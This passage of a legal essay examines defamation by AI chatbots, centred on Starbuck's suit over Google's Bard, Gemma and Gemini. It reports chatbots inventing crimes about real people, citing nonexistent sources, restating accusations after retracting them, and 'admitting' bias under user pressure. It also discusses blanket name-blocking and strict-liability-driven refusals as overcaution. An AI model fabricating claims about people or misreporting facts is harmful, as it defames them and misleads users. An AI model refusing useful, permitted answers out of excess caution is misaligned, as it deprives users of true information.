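ABA Journal reports that Google publicly replied that most of the allegations related to hallucinations in Bard, which it had addressed in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as one about Bard. But the statements about Spencer are background, and the 22 statements date from 2025. Many of the 22 came from Gemma, the model that also produced the false accusation about Senator Blackburn.

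On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. Google had argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements, had not shown actual malice, and had not shown damage as Tennessee law requires. The judge found that Starbuck had alleged enough on each point, partly because a suit in Delaware survives this stage if success is conceivable, even if it is unlikely. Starbuck said he feared that someone would attack him or his family, and this was enough to allege damage under either state's law, so the judge didn't have to choose between them.

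The notices were the most important evidence of malice. The judge had not seen them, because neither side had filed them. She reasoned that they might have identified the same 22 falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them but did nothing. Google objected that notifying its lawyers was not the same as notifying its engineers. Adams was not convinced that the legal department was the wrong place to send the notices, since managing such a product is a team effort.

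The notices came before all 22 statements, which is a problem for Starbuck. They could have warned Google about the shooting story only if its software had already generated it. Otherwise, Starbuck will have to persuade a jury that Google was reckless because it knew its tools kept inventing crimes about him, even if it didn't know which one they would invent next. The argument about the editor and the reporter would help him, but no court has yet accepted it for an AI.

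Adams left most of the large questions open. The facts are allegations. For this motion only, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, and both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure. The judge did not decide whose state of mind at Google counts, and Google's motion did not rely on Section 230. No later ruling in the case seems to be public.

### The chatbot as a witness

Starbuck's complaint uses output from Google's AI, Gemini, as evidence against Google. Gemini allegedly generated text saying that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked, and that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. That figure was important to the ruling because Adams used it to infer that other people had received the 22 statements.

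Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to rely on a system that, by his own account, constantly made things up. Adams replied that rejecting the AI's figure would mean assuming that the AI's output was never true, and that it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and counted them correctly. She treated the claim of deliberate bias the same way, though she called the theory "sensational".

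Volokh considers these admissions red herrings because he doubts that an AI's statements about the facts or the law are evidence of either. The way chatbots work supports his doubt. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other users' conversations, and it learns about its own design mostly from text, as it does about anything else. When it gives an exact figure for something it can't count, the figure looks made up, much like an invented birthday. A user who spends an hour accusing a chatbot of bias also pushes it toward admitting bias.

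Starbuck may therefore be relying on one invented claim to prove how widely the others spread. The ruling is defensible under Delaware's rules, which *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) describes as unusually permissive. Google's logs should show the actual number, and Starbuck can now ask for them. Testimony from the woman who approached him because a member of her mothers' group had looked him up on Google AI would be much better evidence, if he can find her. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that Starbuck would probably have to name her.

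### What a provider can do about each kind of falsehood

Before answering the customer, the provider's software can guard against an unreliable blog post by ranking official registers above personal blogs, naming the blog as the only source, or leaving the page out. Each option has a drawback. For example, ranking official sources first would also push down a post by a blogger who found real rats before the inspectors did.

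*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, a 2024 paper by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, tested how models weigh sources on their own. The models read web pages that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A page persuaded them mainly by being relevant to the question. Features that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, made little difference. The blog post about rats is extremely relevant to a question about rats at the bakery, while the register, which lists no closure, is less so. Newer models may do better, and a provider can add its own ranking of sources, but the study suggests that a model that can read sources won't necessarily judge them well.

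When an AI invents a claim, software can compare the answer with the pages it cites and withhold whatever they don't support. Starbuck alleges that Gemma backed its accusations with nonexistent articles from Rolling Stone, NBC News and others, and that many of the links were dead. It also cited the congressional report on the Capitol riot, which exists but doesn't mention him. Software can easily detect a dead link, and it can also read a real source to check whether it supports the claim. A provider that did neither would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care, at least if it offered the product to the public and not as a bare model for developers.

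The two kinds of falsehood also differ once somebody complains. If the baker complains about the rats, the provider must decide whether to believe the baker or the blogger. American courts have long accepted that a publisher need not believe a subject's denial, because guilty people deny things too. If the baker complains about the kitchen fire, the provider can search for a source and find none. All the evidence then supports the baker, and the provider has little excuse for leaving the claim up. So a notice about an invented claim should establish the provider's knowledge, and therefore its fault, more quickly than a notice about a repeated one. This is one of the clearer reasons for treating inventions more severely.

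### Whether corrections hold

An invented claim is hard to correct even after the provider has been notified, because there is no page to take down and the software can invent the claim again in different words. James Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, but the false claim that he had received a life sentence allegedly reappeared in June 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges in his amended complaint that Google failed to take reasonable steps for seventeen months.

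Corrections can fail within a single conversation. According to Starbuck, an answer from Gemma on 14 August 2025 retracted the accusation of sexual abuse as a fabrication, but also claimed that the women it had made up had really complained about workplace mistreatment. Later answers that day repeated the sexual accusations. A correction in a chat normally affects only that chat, so the victim cannot tell from the assistant's apology what the next user will read.

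Starbuck had a similar experience with Meta, which he sued in 2025 and later settled with. According to The Daily Signal, he alleged that Meta's voice assistant still told users he had pleaded guilty over the Capitol riot, even after the company had supposedly fixed the problem. These are claimants' accounts of the worst cases, and people whose corrections lasted have no reason to sue.

Research on altering what a model has learned gives some independent reason for doubt. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Roi Cohen and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that change a single fact inside a model. A model that has learned who someone's father is should also give the right siblings, for example, but the edited models often failed such tests. Putting the new fact into the model's input worked better. The models were small by present standards, but the result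 suggests that a provider should keep corrections in a list outside the model and have its software add the right one whenever a question mentions the bakery. Such a list would not reach copies of a model that others have downloaded. When Blackburn complained about Gemma, Google removed it from a website where developers could try it, but the downloaded copies remained in use.

Web search can also stop an assistant from repeating a claim it invented. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man he had been convicted of murdering his own children, and had mixed in true details such as his home town. ChatGPT stopped making the claim after OpenAI gave it web search, though noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model. Search would help the bakery in the same way if the assistant found its opening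 hours, but would harm it if the assistant found the blog.

The bluntest correction is to block any answer that contains the name of the person falsely accused. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever an answer would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Such a block works however the software words the accusation, but it also stops true statements about the person and everyone else with the same name. Blocking a bakery's name would keep an assistant from telling customers that the bakery was open.

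### Would strict liability make assistants refuse?

Critics of liability expect a larger version of what happened with the names ChatGPT couldn't print. A provider that had to pay for every falsehood its assistant repeated, however careful it had been, might stop passing on warnings altogether. Whether it would stop depends on how much it earns from answers, how much checking costs, and how many errors a check misses.

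Suppose an assistant finds hygiene warnings about ten businesses, and nine of the warnings are true. Answering customers' questions about each business earns the provider $50. Each true warning is worth $2,000 to the customers who avoid a dirty kitchen, and a false one costs the business $10,000. Checking a warning against the register costs $5 and catches nine out of ten false warnings. The table gives the provider's average profit on the ten businesses under three rules. The figures are invented and serve only to compare the rules.

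| Rule | Warn without checking | Check, then answer | Refuse to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for every false warning | −$9,500 | −$550 | $0 |
| Liability only for failing to check | −$9,500 | $450 | $0 |
| Liability only after a complaint | $500 | $450 | $0 |

If the provider is strictly liable, it refuses to answer, and customers lose true warnings worth $18,000. If it is liable only for carelessness, it checks and then answers, but the false warnings it misses still cost businesses $1,000 on average, for which nobody compensates them. If it is liable only after a complaint, it doesn't check.

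The critics' fear that strict liability would stop the provider from answering is therefore reasonable, but that outcome isn't inevitable. In this example, the provider would keep answering if its check caught about 96% of false warnings, and the prospect of paying damages would give it a reason to build such a check. It could also show links instead of a summary. Another problem is that the republication rule, applied without considering fault, gives a provider no legal reason to name the blog.

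The trade-off is different for inventions, because customers lose almost nothing when the assistant declines to make up a closure. Liability would also offset the tests that reward guessing. If a wrong answer lost even a tenth of a point, a guess with a one in twenty chance of being right would lose 0.045 points on average, and admitting ignorance would be better. The argument that liability suppresses useful answers is therefore a much better defence for repeating than for inventing, as long as the software can tell when it has no source.

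Nobody seems to have measured how liability rules change what assistants refuse to answer, so the evidence is indirect. Chatbots stopped declining NewsGuard's prompts within a year with no obvious change in the law, so commercial motives matter a great deal. Legal pressure has also been slight. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that, as of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants US courts to change that, while Volokh and Bambauer discuss the risk of a wave of costly lawsuits.

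### Would notice leave victims to police every answer?

A rule that requires providers to act only after a complaint has the opposite weakness. It leaves victims to watch for false claims, although only the provider can see all the answers. Starbuck has lawyers, a large following and a senior Google director among his readers on X, yet by his account two years of complaints changed little. The reply to the Munich publisher's first demand referred its lawyers to an online form. The baker has a business to run and little time to monitor an AI's answers.

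Notice can also be abused, as the judges in *Zeran* feared. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study of copyright takedown requests drawn from a collection of more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. They judged almost a third of those they examined to be of questionable validity. A provider that removed hygiene warnings after every complaint would also remove accurate warnings about dirty kitchens.

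Much also depends on whether a notice covers later rewordings of the claim. European law addresses this for social networks, and the same rule could apply to assistants. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove posts whose message is essentially the same as one already found unlawful, as long as the host doesn't have to judge each new version for itself. Such an order would cover the claim about rats in any wording, and perhaps a claim about vermin, but not a new claim about a fire.

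That limit makes sense for a social network, where other people write the posts, but it fits an assistant less well, because the provider's own software writes each new false story. Once the assistant is proven to have invented a claim about the bakery, the provider could reasonably owe the bakery more than deleting the sentence. It could ask its own assistant "Is this bakery open?" every week for a year and check the answers against the register. This would cost very little for one shop, and the baker could not do it nearly as well.
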